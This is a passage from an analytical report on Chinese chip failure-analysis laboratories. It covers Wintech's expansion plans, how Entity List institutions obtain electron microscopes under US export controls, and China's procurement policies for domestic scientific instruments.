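The Qingdao laboratory would have 56 instruments, 42 for failure analysis and 14 for materials analysis. The equipment budget is 288 million yuan, or about 5 million per instrument. That is half the price of a FIB or TEM, so many of the 56 must be cheaper machines. Zhonghui's note lists hourly prices from 100 to 8,000 yuan, which also suggests that many are cheaper. Wintech actually charged about 950 to 8,000 yuan an hour for the main types of instrument in the first half of 2026. The top price is about $1,100, roughly seven times what the American university facility mentioned earlier charges companies for its TEM.

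Wintech plans to add FIBs, TEMs and nanoprobers in Suzhou for high-performance processors, memory and advanced packaging. It also plans to buy equipment that tests the reliability of large AI chips by running them at high power for long periods, a service it has not offered before.

Wintech's forecast of 212 million yuan in annual revenue from Qingdao at full output is ambitious. Its existing laboratory in the city earned 20 million in 2025, and its Fujian laboratory, the largest of the five branches that Zhonghui compares, earned 76 million. Wintech warns that it may not find enough customers for the added capacity, and that the new projects will add 102 million yuan a year in depreciation and similar charges. It already had 729 million yuan of long-term loans at the end of March 2026.

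Delivery times for the instruments are less clear. Wintech cites the long purchasing time for advanced equipment as one reason to expand before it runs out of capacity. It expects each of the two new projects to take two years, and Qingdao would reach full output only in the fourth year after work starts, but these periods also include construction, installation and hiring. The previous project was ready about 12 months after Wintech's stock-market listing, though the company may have ordered some machines before it received the money from investors. Henan Polytechnic University allowed its supplier 12 months to deliver a single TEM.

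### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Wintech's spending table groups the instruments by type and doesn't name their makers. The FIBs, TEMs and nanoprobers are expensive, and imports dominate the high end of the market, so most of them are probably foreign.

The offering document opens with five major risks: falling profits, unused capacity, higher depreciation, research that fails to keep up with customers' needs, and stronger competition. Neither export controls nor the supply of foreign instruments is among them, which suggests that in October 2026 Wintech did not regard access to tools as one of its most pressing problems. This evidence is weak because Chinese companies have reasons not to draw attention to a dependence on foreign suppliers, and a company can describe a risk elsewhere in the document.

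The machines already in use also need spare parts. Wintech lists ion sources, chemicals and sample holders among the supplies it buys regularly. It spent 30 million yuan on such supplies for failure and materials analysis in 2025. Maintenance, utilities and supporting staff cost another 56 million. Zhonghui's note doesn't divide these sums between foreign and Chinese suppliers. If foreign makers stopped sending parts and engineers, the effect would depend on how many spares Wintech had in stock and whether anyone in China could repair the machines.

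### The size of the third-party market

Wintech cites three estimates of its market for 2025, and the largest is almost eight times the smallest because they measure different things. The research firm QY Research puts third-party failure analysis and materials analysis of semiconductors in China at 5.49 billion yuan. The consultancy 集微咨询 (JW Insights), cited in Wintech's feasibility report, puts all third-party semiconductor analysis at 12.55 billion yuan, rising to 18.15 billion in 2027. 灼识咨询 (China Insights Consultancy) puts integrated-circuit testing in mainland China at 43.2 billion yuan, and Wintech expects that market to more than double by 2028, based on the same firm's forecast.

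The first estimate fits the subject best, because routine testing of finished chips needs very different equipment from failure analysis. Wintech earned 454 million yuan in China from failure and materials analysis in 2025, or 8.3 percent of that market. None of the three estimates is strictly independent of the companies' interests, because Wintech chose which to cite in documents meant to attract investors.

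If other third-party laboratories have as many machines per yuan of revenue as Wintech, its market share implies that China's third-party laboratories together own roughly 360 FIBs, 90 TEMs and 60 nanoprobers. This calculation multiplies one uncertain estimate by another, and Wintech probably has more advanced tools than a typical rival, so the real numbers could easily be half as large. The results are consistent with the earlier national estimates, though chipmakers' own nanoprobers could bring the national total above 100.

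Those in-house laboratories are the largest gap in the public figures. Wintech promotes a model it calls "Labless", in which chip companies leave analysis to outside laboratories, just as many already leave manufacturing to outside factories. It argues that a company's own laboratory is overloaded while a new product is in development and idle at other times. If so, chipmakers have spare machine time that doesn't appear in any public figure. But Wintech wants these companies as customers, so it has an interest in making their laboratories look inefficient.

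Wintech names three rivals, MA-tek (闳康), Sushi iST (苏试宜特) and Giga Force (季丰电子), as leading companies that have recently built new laboratories. MA-tek is Taiwanese and has laboratories outside mainland China, so only part of its equipment belongs in a total for China. Sushi iST was the Shanghai business of iST, another Taiwanese company, until the mainland firm Sushi Testing bought the business in 2019. Giga Force is based in Shanghai. GRG Metrology, a listed company controlled by Guangzhou's city government, analyses chips as one part of a much broader testing and calibration business. Its total revenue or equipment spending would therefore be a poor measure of its failure analysis.

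Machine utilisation can't be compared directly across these companies. Wintech reports that its competitors don't publish it by type of machine, on the grounds that every case is different and a laboratory's capacity can't be worked out from its equipment. This argument has some merit, since one difficult fault can occupy a FIB for days, while a routine cross-section takes a few hours. Sushi Testing has nevertheless forecast the revenue of a chip-analysis project by multiplying machine hours by hourly prices, and Wintech used the same method for Qingdao.

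### State reliability institutes

The best-known state laboratory in this field is CEPREI in Guangzhou, the Fifth Electronics Research Institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It dates from the 1950s and serves both government and industry. Besides failure analysis, it tests electronic products for reliability, calibrates instruments, certifies products and contributes to technical standards. The state-owned electronics group CETC and the two main space groups, CASC and CASIC, also have specialists who check components for their own equipment, such as radars, satellites and rockets.

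A typical job for these groups is destructive physical analysis, in which engineers cut open a few parts from a batch to look for hidden defects before anyone installs the rest. Wintech also sells this service. Satellites and weapons often use chips from much older generations than current AI processors, because designers prefer parts with a long record of reliability. A centre could therefore be very good at its work without being able to make the thinnest lamellae or having a modern nanoprober, so its importance to the state is not evidence that it has these capabilities.

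These institutes are under much less pressure than Wintech to publish details. An auditor signs Wintech's yearly accounts, and the exchange can demand an explanation when a number looks odd, as it did in August. A state institute that isn't listed on an exchange can decide what to put on its website. To attract customers, it may show its most impressive microscope without mentioning the instrument's age or how often it works. It may also leave out instruments used for military projects. Its public equipment list could therefore make it look stronger or weaker than it is.

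Accreditation is more reliable evidence, but only of whether a laboratory can carry out particular tests competently. The national accreditation body, CNAS, sends assessors to check this. Wintech has CNAS accreditation for more than 90 kinds of test and a second official approval, CMA, for more than 30. A similar certificate would be good evidence that a state institute can perform the listed tests, but it would not show how many suitable machines the institute has or whether they can handle the newest chips.

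For a project that mattered to the government, a state institute could rent machines from a commercial laboratory. At the hourly prices Wintech reports for its main instruments, renting a FIB, a TEM and a nanoprober around the clock for 30 days would cost between about 2 million and 17 million yuan, or at most about $2.5 million. An ordinary customer might have to wait for a free machine, but the government could ask the laboratory to postpone other work, and a company that depends on official approvals and state-backed customers would find it hard to refuse. Wintech probably has at least ten FIBs in Suzhou alone, so renting one out for a month would delay some customers' work but not halt its business. The laboratory would also have to provide some of its engineers.

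## How Entity List institutions obtain instruments, from rules, tenders and published papers

Some of the Chinese organisations most likely to study a protected AI chip can't freely buy American equipment because they are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send organisations on the list any goods covered by US export rules. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. The list also includes universities that do military research, such as Beihang University in Beijing.

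Listing makes some purchases slower and riskier, but listed institutions still have several lawful ways to get or use a good microscope. There are also illegal ways, but no known US enforcement case involves an electron microscope or a FIB, so the evidence about illegal purchases comes from cases involving other equipment.

### What a listing forbids

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the list and can add an organisation when specific facts suggest a risk to US national security or foreign policy. According to a BIS enforcement document, a supplier then needs a licence to send that organisation anything that falls under US export rules. This applies to shipments from the United States or third countries and to transfers inside China.

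The licence requirement covers far more than advanced technology. Items that fall under the export rules but aren't on their detailed list of sensitive items are labelled EAR99, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Ordinary Chinese companies can usually buy EAR99 goods without a licence, but companies on the Entity List can't. An American-made pump or sample holder for an old microscope could therefore need a licence. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) describes Coastal PVA Technology's April 2026 settlement with BIS over sales of EAR99 items to Chinese buyers on the Entity List.

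Exporters can apply for a licence, but BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the general policy for listed organisations as a "presumption of denial". Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-production equipment, feared that licensing delays could put $1 billion a year of business with SMIC at risk, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks. Applied began sending partly built machines to its Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to China without a licence. Applied had wrongly concluded that the work in Korea took the machines outside US rules. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay twice that, the legal maximum.

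A listing doesn't oblige an organisation to give up equipment it already has.

### Which foreign-made microscopes fall under US rules

Most of China's imported microscopes come from Europe and Japan, and many may be outside US rules. But a foreign-made machine is covered if it passes through the United States on its way to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$4.25 million penalty for export violations* stresses this point in its account of a chipmaker that sent about 600 samples from the United States to China, where they apparently reached a listed company.

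Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign product that never enters the United States is still generally subject to US controls on sales to China if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, paid $1 million over 19 violations that included errors in this calculation, according to The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Fines Thermal Camera Exporter $1 Million for China Export Violations*.

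The "foreign direct product" rule covers some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. BIS used this rule against the German company Bosch, which agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for sending Huawei $72 million worth of sensors and car software.

Whether US rules apply to a microscope from JEOL in Japan or Zeiss in Germany therefore depends on its parts, the technology behind it and the buyer. Outsiders usually can't tell without the maker's parts list. Thermo Fisher is American but builds many of its microscopes in Europe, so its nationality alone doesn't determine whether the rules apply, though those microscopes may well contain more American parts than a Japanese rival's.

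Since September 2024 the United States has also controlled one type of microscope regardless of who buys it. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence for certain SEMs designed to image chips, with a presumption of denial for a group of countries that includes China. BIS's stated reason is that a specialised SEM can help engineers reverse-engineer a chip's design. The rule also controls software that lines up SEM images of a chip's layers and turns them into a layout or circuit description.

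According to *Classification Details*, an online copy of the entry, this control covers only machines that position the chip to within 30 nanometres, measure that position with lasers, record images of more than 200 million pixels, and need less than 5 percent overlap between neighbouring images. These are features of a machine that photographs large areas of a chip automatically. An ordinary laboratory SEM can produce very sharp images without having all of them. The entry doesn't cover TEMs or stand-alone FIBs, though other entries may cover some of these. A laboratory that already knew where a security circuit was could probably examine it with an uncontrolled SEM, but finding the circuit would take longer.

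BIS says the control is consistent with rules in several partner countries, and it waives the licence requirement for trade with countries that have equivalent rules. Japan, for example, proposed its own controls on SEMs for chip analysis in 2024.

The larger difference is that a US listing restricts almost everything subject to US rules that a named organisation might buy, while the other supplier countries mainly restrict particular products and uses. The Netherlands, Germany and Czechia share the European Union's list of sensitive goods, but each issues its own licences and can add items. They can also stop some sales of unlisted goods for military use. Britain has a separate list and similar powers. Japan publishes a list of foreign organisations, but the concern is weapons of mass destruction. A university on the US list can therefore buy an ordinary European microscope, as long as US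 rules don't apply and the seller has no reason to suspect a military use.

### Companies that listed organisations own

For most of its history, the Entity List applied only to organisations that BIS had named. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations own at least 50 percent. It also told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

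This affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, so whether the rule returns in January probably depends more on trade talks than on concerns about microscopes.

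As of early December 2026, a company that isn't on the list can buy American equipment on ordinary terms, even if a listed organisation owns the whole company. It still can't pass the equipment on to its owner without a licence, since that would be a transfer inside China. This limit must be hard to enforce when a subsidiary shares a building and staff with its parent, because an American official would have to find out who uses the machine. There is no known case of a listed institution getting a microscope this way, so it is unclear how much the suspension matters for failure analysis.

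### Lawful routes

The easiest way for a listed organisation to have a foreign microscope is to have bought it before the listing. The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, after China's microscope imports had grown quickly for several years. With the 15-year service life assumed earlier, a TEM that SMIC bought in 2019 would last until 2034. SMIC doesn't publish an inventory, but a chipmaker of its size very probably bought such machines while it could do so freely.

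Buying from a non-American maker is the obvious choice for a new machine. Tescan, a Czech company based in Brno, has sold its microscopes in China since 2003 through Chinese partners and distributors, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Using distributors is common in this business and not improper, but Tescan may know less about the final users than it would if it sold to them directly.

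Universities with defence links still seek foreign microscopes through public tenders. Xi'an Jiaotong University invited bids for an SEM that could automatically photograph large areas and stitch the images together, and it expressly allowed imported products. An Australian database of Chinese universities rates the university as high risk because of its defence laboratories, according to *Nothing of interest in a small country?*, a Sinopsis study of Czech academic ties with China. That rating doesn't mean the university is on the Entity List. It wanted the SEM mainly for studying the structure and composition of materials. Image stitching is one of the features covered by the US control on chip-imaging SEMs, but a machine wouldn't be controlled for that feature alone.

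A tender shows only what the buyer wanted. An award notice adds the winner and often the model and price, which would identify a foreign machine. But the supplier could still fail to deliver the machine, for instance because it didn't get a licence.

Scientific papers are better evidence of use. Authors normally name their microscope in the methods section, so a paper from Beihang with images from a new Thermo Fisher TEM would prove that the authors had access to one. It wouldn't prove that Beihang owned it, because a co-author at another university might have taken the images. It also wouldn't usually show when the owner bought the microscope. But if the model came out after the university was listed, the university must have either bought it after the listing or had access to someone else's.

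Using someone else's machine is easy to arrange. Westlake University in Hangzhou has a Helios 5 Hydra CX, a recent Thermo Fisher dual-beam built in Czechia, whose electron beam resolves 0.6 nanometres. According to the university's equipment page, the instrument was made in October 2024, bought the following month and added to the sharing system in March 2025. Only the university's own people may operate it, but outsiders can send in samples.

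If a listed institution sent a sample to Westlake, it would receive images and measurements, and the dual-beam would stay at Westlake. This probably wouldn't count as a transfer of the machine unless Westlake had bought it on the institution's behalf. There is no sign that Westlake has done such work for a listed institution, but its page wouldn't show it if it had. Commercial laboratories such as Wintech could provide the same service, and they don't name most of their customers either.

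The US government has tried to close a similar gap in computing. In November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which Chinese users can reach through data centres in other countries. The rule doesn't cover microscopes, and a comparable rule for them would be much harder to enforce because the machines are already in China and Chinese laboratories run them.

The remaining lawful route is to buy a Chinese microscope. The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, which the United States put on the Entity List in May 2024, has a joint electron microscopy laboratory with the Chinese maker CIQTEK. CIQTEK (2025) marked the laboratory's first anniversary in December 2025, so the laboratory opened some months after the listing. The two would probably have worked together even without the listing, because CIQTEK grew out of research at USTC.

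### Agents, front companies and used machines

Hiding the real buyer to avoid the licence requirement is illegal. In the case closest to a laboratory purchase, Lin Chen admitted obtaining a wafer-cutting machine for Chengdu GaStone, which he knew was on the Entity List. Chen was acting for a trading company in Nanjing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*.

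Crowell & Moring's *BIS Announces $469,060 Settlement Agreement with California-Based Semiconductor Company* (2021) covers the American side of what appears to be the same affair. The Californian maker Dynatex paid that sum after BIS charged it with conspiring to export a wafer-cutting tool and supplies to two listed companies. A distributor was the go-between, and the shipping papers did not name the Chengdu company. The tool was classified only as EAR99, so an unlisted Chinese company could probably have bought it openly.

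Universities have used intermediaries too. An agent named Qin pleaded guilty to a scheme that sent $100,000 worth of American goods to Northwestern Polytechnical University, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Illegal Exports to Northwestern Polytechnical University*. BIS says at least two of Qin's customers, Northwestern Polytechnical University and the National University of Defense Technology, were on the Entity List, though he had told investigators that none were.

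A larger case involved Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 million penalty for illegal exports* describes how the company and its Chinese subsidiary supplied a listed university through a front company for more than six years. Some of the subsidiary's employees hid what they knew.

The seller's own checks can also fail. According to BIS, an employee named Soong, whose job included checking customers against the Entity List, sold restricted software to Beihang knowing that the university was on the list.

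The same methods would work for a microscope, but a large TEM would be much harder to divert than a small SEM or a box of spare parts. A large TEM needs a specially prepared room, and the maker's engineers usually install it, so they would see where it went.

A dealer in China could sell a used SEM without the maker knowing. If the machine falls under US rules, selling it to a listed organisation still requires a licence, however many owners it has had. BIS pursues transfers inside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026) covers a German engineering group whose Shanghai company helped goods covered by US rules reach SMIC. The goods were EAR99 items for building a chip factory, and Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* presents the case as a warning that companies shouldn't treat that label as low risk. Exyte reported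 itself, but a small dealer in used microscopes has much less reason to do so, and no named case shows how common such sales are.

### How much the controls restrict

The lack of microscope cases could mean that listed organisations rarely buy microscopes illegally, perhaps because the lawful routes are good enough, or that nobody has caught them. The enforcement case closest to failure analysis concerns SP Industries, an American company that paid an $80,000 penalty for four shipments to Huawei and two of its subsidiaries, including its chip-design company HiSilicon, according to BIS (2021). Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* identifies one of the items as a system for heating and cooling equipment under test, worth $26,016. It left the United States in May 2019, the month Huawei was added to the list.

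Cases also take years to become public.

| Company | Goods | Violations | Settlement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynatex | Wafer-cutting tool | December 2015 to January 2020 | August 2021 | Crowell & Moring |
| SP Industries | Temperature-testing systems | From May 2019 | November 2021 | BIS |
| Exyte | Items for a chip factory | March 2021 to March 2022 | By January 2026 | BIS, Crowell & Moring |
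| Applied Materials | Ion implanters | 2021 to 2022 | February 2026 | BIS |
| Bosch | Sensors and car software | September 2020 to September 2024 | June 2026 | BIS |

The settlements came between two and a half and almost six years after the first violation. If a listed university illegally bought a dual-beam in 2024, the public might not hear about it until 2030. The absence of a case is therefore weak evidence that there have been no illegal purchases recently.

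There is better evidence that the controls impose costs. Buyers wouldn't pay agents or set up front companies if they could order directly, and Applied Materials thought the licence requirement endangered a very large amount of business. But in these cases goods still reached listed buyers, sometimes for years. The cases can't show how many purchases the rules prevented, because suppliers seldom announce the orders they turn down.

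The clearest example of a main microscope-making country cancelling a sale involves a different technology. In 2004, Czechia gave in to American pressure and called off a planned sale to China of Věra, a system that locates aircraft from their radio emissions. China later built a system based on it, according to Sinopsis. Sinopsis also reports that in the same year the institute that designs China's nuclear warheads used a Chinese student at a Czech university to try to recruit a Czech scientist and obtain advanced nanotechnology, but the attempt failed. The two episodes show that Washington can sometimes stop a sale that its own rules don't cover, and that Chinese weapons researchers were interested in Czech technology long before the current controls.

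For a laboratory that already has good microscopes, losing service could do more harm than losing the chance to buy another. Tescan (2024) reports that it ended all operations in Russia in early 2022, including repairs and spare parts, because of sanctions. No comparable withdrawal from China is known. Listed institutions may still have trouble getting American parts, which need a licence even when the microscope is Japanese or Czech. Stocks of spares would help for a while, but over 10 or 15 years a laboratory would need either a supplier willing to break the rules or Chinese replacements that work as well as the originals.

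## Policy documents of the campaign for self-reliance in scientific instruments

The Chinese government has tried to reduce the country's dependence on foreign microscopes by funding the development of new instruments and steering public buyers towards Chinese products. Its policy documents are good evidence of what it wants and is willing to pay for, but they can't show whether the instruments work well or laboratories choose them.

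| Date | Issuer | Instrument | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2023 | Science ministry | Grants | Development of scientific instruments and their parts |
| May 2021 | Finance and industry ministries | Quotas, not published | 315 kinds of goods that public bodies buy |
| 2021 | Finance ministry, customs and tax authorities | Tax exemption | Research imports with no adequate Chinese equivalent |
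| September 2022 | Central bank and finance ministry | Subsidised loans | New equipment for universities, hospitals and others |
| March 2024 | State Council | Renewal programme | Old equipment in industry, education, health and other fields |
| September 2025 | State Council | 20 percent price preference | Chinese products in government procurement from 2026 |
| October 2025 | Communist Party's Central Committee | Five-year plan proposals | Priorities for 2026 to 2030 |
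| December 2025 (reported) | Not named | Minimum domestic share | Equipment for new chip production |

### The 2018 list

In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under the science ministry, ran a series on 35 technologies that China had to import. The Korea Times links China's sense of urgency to the American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE earlier that year. The education ministry republished a summary of the series in 2020. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the summary as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021).

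TEMs are number 23 on the list and SEMs number 35. According to the summary, no Chinese company made TEMs, and users had to wait for spare parts from abroad. China was buying hundreds of SEMs a year for more than $100 million, and Chinese machines accounted for only 5 to 10 percent, though it is unclear whether this share is by value or by number of machines.

The list was journalism, not a formal plan. Its entry on TEMs is about imaging frozen proteins, and chips were not the main reason for including them. The list omits focused ion beams and nanoprobers, which a failure-analysis laboratory needs as much as it needs a TEM.

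CSET also analysed the newspaper's explanations for China's dependence. Many Chinese companies bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and university inventions often failed to become products. More research money would therefore not be enough if nobody wanted to buy the resulting products.

### Grants for instruments and parts

China had a special fund for instruments in its 2011 to 2015 plan, before the list existed, and a successor programme began in 2016. The 2018 call for proposals, *“重大科学仪器设备开发”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南*, offered about 600 million yuan for 53 topics. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology offered 1.013 billion yuan for 133 topics, under a broader programme that also covers laboratory chemicals, research animals and scientific data.

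The total grew by more than two-thirds, but the average per topic fell from about 11 million yuan to less than 8 million. That is less than the 14 million yuan Henan Polytechnic University agreed to pay for a single TEM. A grant of this size could pay for work on an electron source or a detector, but hardly for developing a whole advanced microscope unless the company adds a lot of its own money.

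None of these totals separates electron microscopes from other instruments. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *国家重点研发计划“基础科研条件与重大科学仪器设备研发”重点专项2021年度指南拟立项项目公示清单*, a list of projects chosen for funding, includes one for a very stable high-voltage power supply. Electron microscopes need such a supply, but so do several other kinds of instrument.

In *Innovation in life science instruments driven by artificial intelligence and interdisciplinary integration*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a national shift from assembling and imitating whole instruments to developing core parts, such as bright electron sources. The shift may be less sharp than they suggest, because the 2018 call already treated core parts as the place to start.

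Officials also seem to have taken the complaints about quality seriously. The 2023 call is for reliable, durable, easy-to-use instruments that users are willing to use. The draft call for 2024, *“基础科研条件与重大科学仪器设备研发”重点专项2024年度项目申报指南*, sets measurable conditions. A new mass spectrometer, for example, must have Chinese core parts, pass tests by an outside body, satisfy trial users and run for an average of at least 3,000 hours between failures. A microscope that barely met this standard would break down nearly twice a year if used as heavily as the SEM in Ningbo.

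### The 2021 quotas and a tax break for imports

Chinese law already requires public bodies to buy domestic goods, but they can get permission to import when no suitable Chinese product is available. In May 2021 the finance and industry ministries sent public buyers Document 551, an unpublished 70-page guide to auditing such imports. According to Reuters' *China quietly sets new ‘buy Chinese’ targets for state companies* (2021), a former US official obtained a copy and read parts of it to the news agency. The guide sets domestic shares of 25 to 100 percent for 315 items.

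City A.M.'s *China sets ‘buy Chinese’ targets for state companies against US trade deal* mentions testing machinery among the guide's items. It is unclear whether the guide also sets a quota for electron microscopes. According to Nikkei's *Beijing quietly pushes localities to buy Chinese in high tech*, it is also unclear whether the shares refer to volume or value. The difference could be large for microscopes. If a university bought nine small Chinese SEMs for 1 million yuan each and one imported TEM for 14 million, its purchases would be 90 percent domestic by number but 39 percent by value.

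Another 2021 policy made imports cheaper. The finance ministry, customs and tax authorities exempted research institutes and universities from import taxes on equipment that China can't make or whose Chinese versions don't perform well enough. Electron microscopes already enter free of duty, so the main saving is the 13 percent value-added tax, or 1.3 million yuan on a TEM worth 10 million. The exemption covered the plan period up to 2025. It suggests that the government did not want to make scientists give up better foreign instruments before Chinese ones were ready.

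### Loans, renewal money and new chip factories

In September 2022 the central bank offered at least 200 billion yuan of cheap funding to banks that lent for new equipment. The finance ministry paid 2.5 percentage points of the interest, so borrowers paid no more than 0.7 percent a year. A university that borrowed 10 million yuan for a TEM would have owed at most 70,000 yuan in interest a year, compared with 320,000 at the unsubsidised rate of 3.2 percent. The offer was brief, and much of its purpose was to support a weak economy by the end of that year.

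The State Council followed in March 2024 with a programme to renew equipment across the economy, including teaching and research equipment at universities. That summer the government set aside about 300 billion yuan from special bonds for this programme and for consumer trade-ins. How much of this was spent on microscopes is unknown. Both the loans and the renewal money could pay for imports, so in the short term they may have helped foreign makers more than Chinese ones.

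A stricter rule reportedly applies to chip factories. According to news reports from December 2025, which relied on unnamed sources, officials were telling chipmakers that at least half of the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese. No public document contains the rule, and officials reportedly relax it for advanced production lines, where Chinese equipment is not always available.

Even a strict version of the quota would put little pressure on a factory's failure-analysis laboratory. If a factory spent 20 billion yuan on equipment, ten imported TEMs and ten imported dual-beams at 10 million yuan each would cost 200 million yuan, or 1 percent of the total. The factory could meet the quota with Chinese production machines and still buy every microscope abroad.

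In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The proposals call for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in high-end instruments, chips, machine tools and a few other fields. This puts instruments near the top of the government's technology priorities, but the category is broad, and the proposals set no target for microscopes.

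### How the price preference works

Since 1 January 2026, public buyers have had to compare bids as if Chinese products were 20 percent cheaper. The State Council's General Office issued this rule in September 2025. It applies only when Chinese and other products compete in the same tender.

Suppose a university wants a field-emission SEM, and a foreign supplier bids 3 million yuan while a Chinese supplier bids 3.3 million. The foreign price is realistic, since Zhejiang University lists a German-made Zeiss that it bought for 2.976 million in 2020. Tenders for goods generally give at least 30 of 100 points for price, with full marks for the lowest bid and proportionally fewer for the others.

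| | Chinese SEM | Imported SEM |
|---|---|---|
| Price offered (million yuan) | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Price points without the preference | 27.3 | 30.0 |
| Price used for comparison (million yuan) | 2.64 | 3.00 |
| Price points with the preference | 30.0 | 26.4 |

With the preference, the Chinese supplier leads by 3.6 points instead of trailing by 2.7. If it wins, the university still pays the full 3.3 million. The Chinese supplier could bid up to 3.75 million before the foreign bid became cheaper in the comparison. But the other 70 points are for criteria such as technical performance and service, so a clearly better foreign microscope can still win.

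Small Chinese companies can get a larger discount. Shanghai's finance bureau explained in April 2026 that buyers should add the small-firm discount to the 20 percent. With a 10 percent small-firm discount, the Chinese bid would count as 2.31 million yuan, and its lead would grow to 6.9 points.

When a supplier offers several products together, the whole bid gets the discount if Chinese products make up at least 80 percent of the cost. The Shanghai Environmental Monitoring Center, for example, wanted a metal-coating device and a database of algae along with its small SEM. A supplier offering an imported microscope wouldn't get the discount by including a Chinese coating device, because the microscope would make up most of the cost.

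The definition of a Chinese product is still loose. The supplier has to make the product in China from parts or materials, and relabeling an import isn't enough. The government also plans to require a minimum share of Chinese components, but it has given itself five years to set the shares, followed by transition periods of three to five years. Until then, a microscope assembled in China counts as Chinese even if its electron source and lenses are foreign. The finance and industry ministries have confirmed that production in bonded zones, which are inside China but have special customs treatment, also counts.

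### Objections and official replies

Foreign suppliers object that these rules shut them out of a large market. The former official who described Document 551 to Reuters argued that China had promised, when it joined the World Trade Organization, not to issue such internal documents, and that the guide broke the spirit of China's 2020 trade deal with the United States. Global Trade Alert's *Establishment of local content requirements for the procurement of 315 items* records no date on which China withdrew the guide.

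In October 2021 the finance ministry told local governments to treat foreign-invested companies in China the same as domestic ones. Caixin's *China Reminds Local Governments It's Illegal to Discriminate Against Foreign Companies* (2021) adds that just over a third of respondents to an American Chamber of Commerce survey reported unfair treatment in public procurement. The ministry again promised equal treatment when it published the draft price preference in December 2024, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

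This reply addresses who owns a company, but the preference depends on where the product is made. Thermo Fisher could qualify for the discount by building microscopes in China, but those it ships from Brno would not qualify even under equal treatment. Zhou's *New Procurement Rules Favor "Made in China"* therefore advises foreign companies to move production to China, though it also credits the rules with making the market more transparent. The public consultation seems to have changed little, as the European Chamber's *New Regulation on Chinese Government Procurement and the Impact* (2025) describes the final rule as largely consistent with the draft.

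The other official defence, which the news site Huanqiu repeats, is that major economies commonly favour their own products in public procurement. This is partly fair, because the United States also gives domestic goods a price advantage of at least 20 percent in many civilian federal purchases, and China hasn't joined the WTO agreement that opens government procurement to foreign suppliers. But the comparison doesn't excuse unpublished quotas, because a supplier can't challenge or adapt to a rule it isn't allowed to read.

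Chinese scientists have a simpler reason to object, since they want the best tool for their work. A microscope that blurs the relevant detail or breaks down mid-project can do harm that outweighs the money saved. The tax exemption and the possibility of permission to import partly address this objection. They also limit the campaign's reach at the high end, where a laboratory can most easily show that no Chinese machine meets its needs.

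### Tenders before and after

The effect of the price preference is still hard to measure because Guanyan's count of SEM tenders covers 2025, the year before the preference began, and no comparable count for 2026 is known. Individual purchases show more about the earlier policies, but they are too few to establish a trend.

In November 2023 Henan Government Procurement (2023) published a tender for a 300,000-volt TEM with two aberration correctors and a resolution of 0.05 nanometres. Bioland did not unveil what state media called China's first homegrown TEM until two months later, so the buyer almost certainly had to import. The specification also includes a "Flash & Go" system, which looks like a manufacturer's name for a feature. A price preference for Chinese bids would have made no difference, because there were none.

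Westlake University bought foreign dual-beam microscopes both before and after the renewal programme began. Its *聚焦离子束扫描电子显微镜(FIB)* describes a German Zeiss from August 2022, and a Czech-built Helios followed in November 2024. It is not clear how Westlake paid for either machine, so the Helios purchase doesn't prove that renewal money was spent abroad.

Fujian University of Technology's requirements for a dual-beam show how easy it is to misread a tender. Its *聚焦离子束双束扫描电镜（FIB）技术参数* requires a resolution of 2.5 nanometres for the ion beam and 0.6 for the electron beam. Another version accepts 3 and 0.9 nanometres, the figures for Westlake's Zeiss. The stricter 0.6 is the figure for Westlake's Helios. If the looser version came later, which is uncertain, the university may only have wanted a second foreign company to compete, rather than to make room for Chinese bidders. Both versions also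 specify a 230-volt supply, as in Europe, although China's standard is 220 volts, so the university probably worked from a European data sheet.

The trade figures also suggest that public money first increased demand for imports. In OEC's data, Czech microscope exports to China nearly doubled in 2023, when orders paid for with the subsidised loans would have started to arrive. Chip factories may have caused much of this increase, especially if they were buying early because they feared tighter export controls.

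Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, assesses China's 2015 industrial plan. It finds that China reduced many of its import dependencies, but that upgrading its factories sometimes increased demand for highly specialised foreign products. The Chamber represents companies that compete with Chinese ones, so the study may be biased, but its finding about demand fits the microscope trade well.

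Award notices should provide better evidence. When a winning supplier has received the 20 percent discount, the buyer must now publish the supplier's declaration, which gives the factory's name and address. Anyone who collects these declarations could count the microscopes that public buyers accept as Chinese. The count would include foreign brands assembled in China, so it would be a more reliable guide to where the instruments are made than to whose technology they use.

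## Chinese makers of scanning and transmission electron microscopes, from their own disclosures

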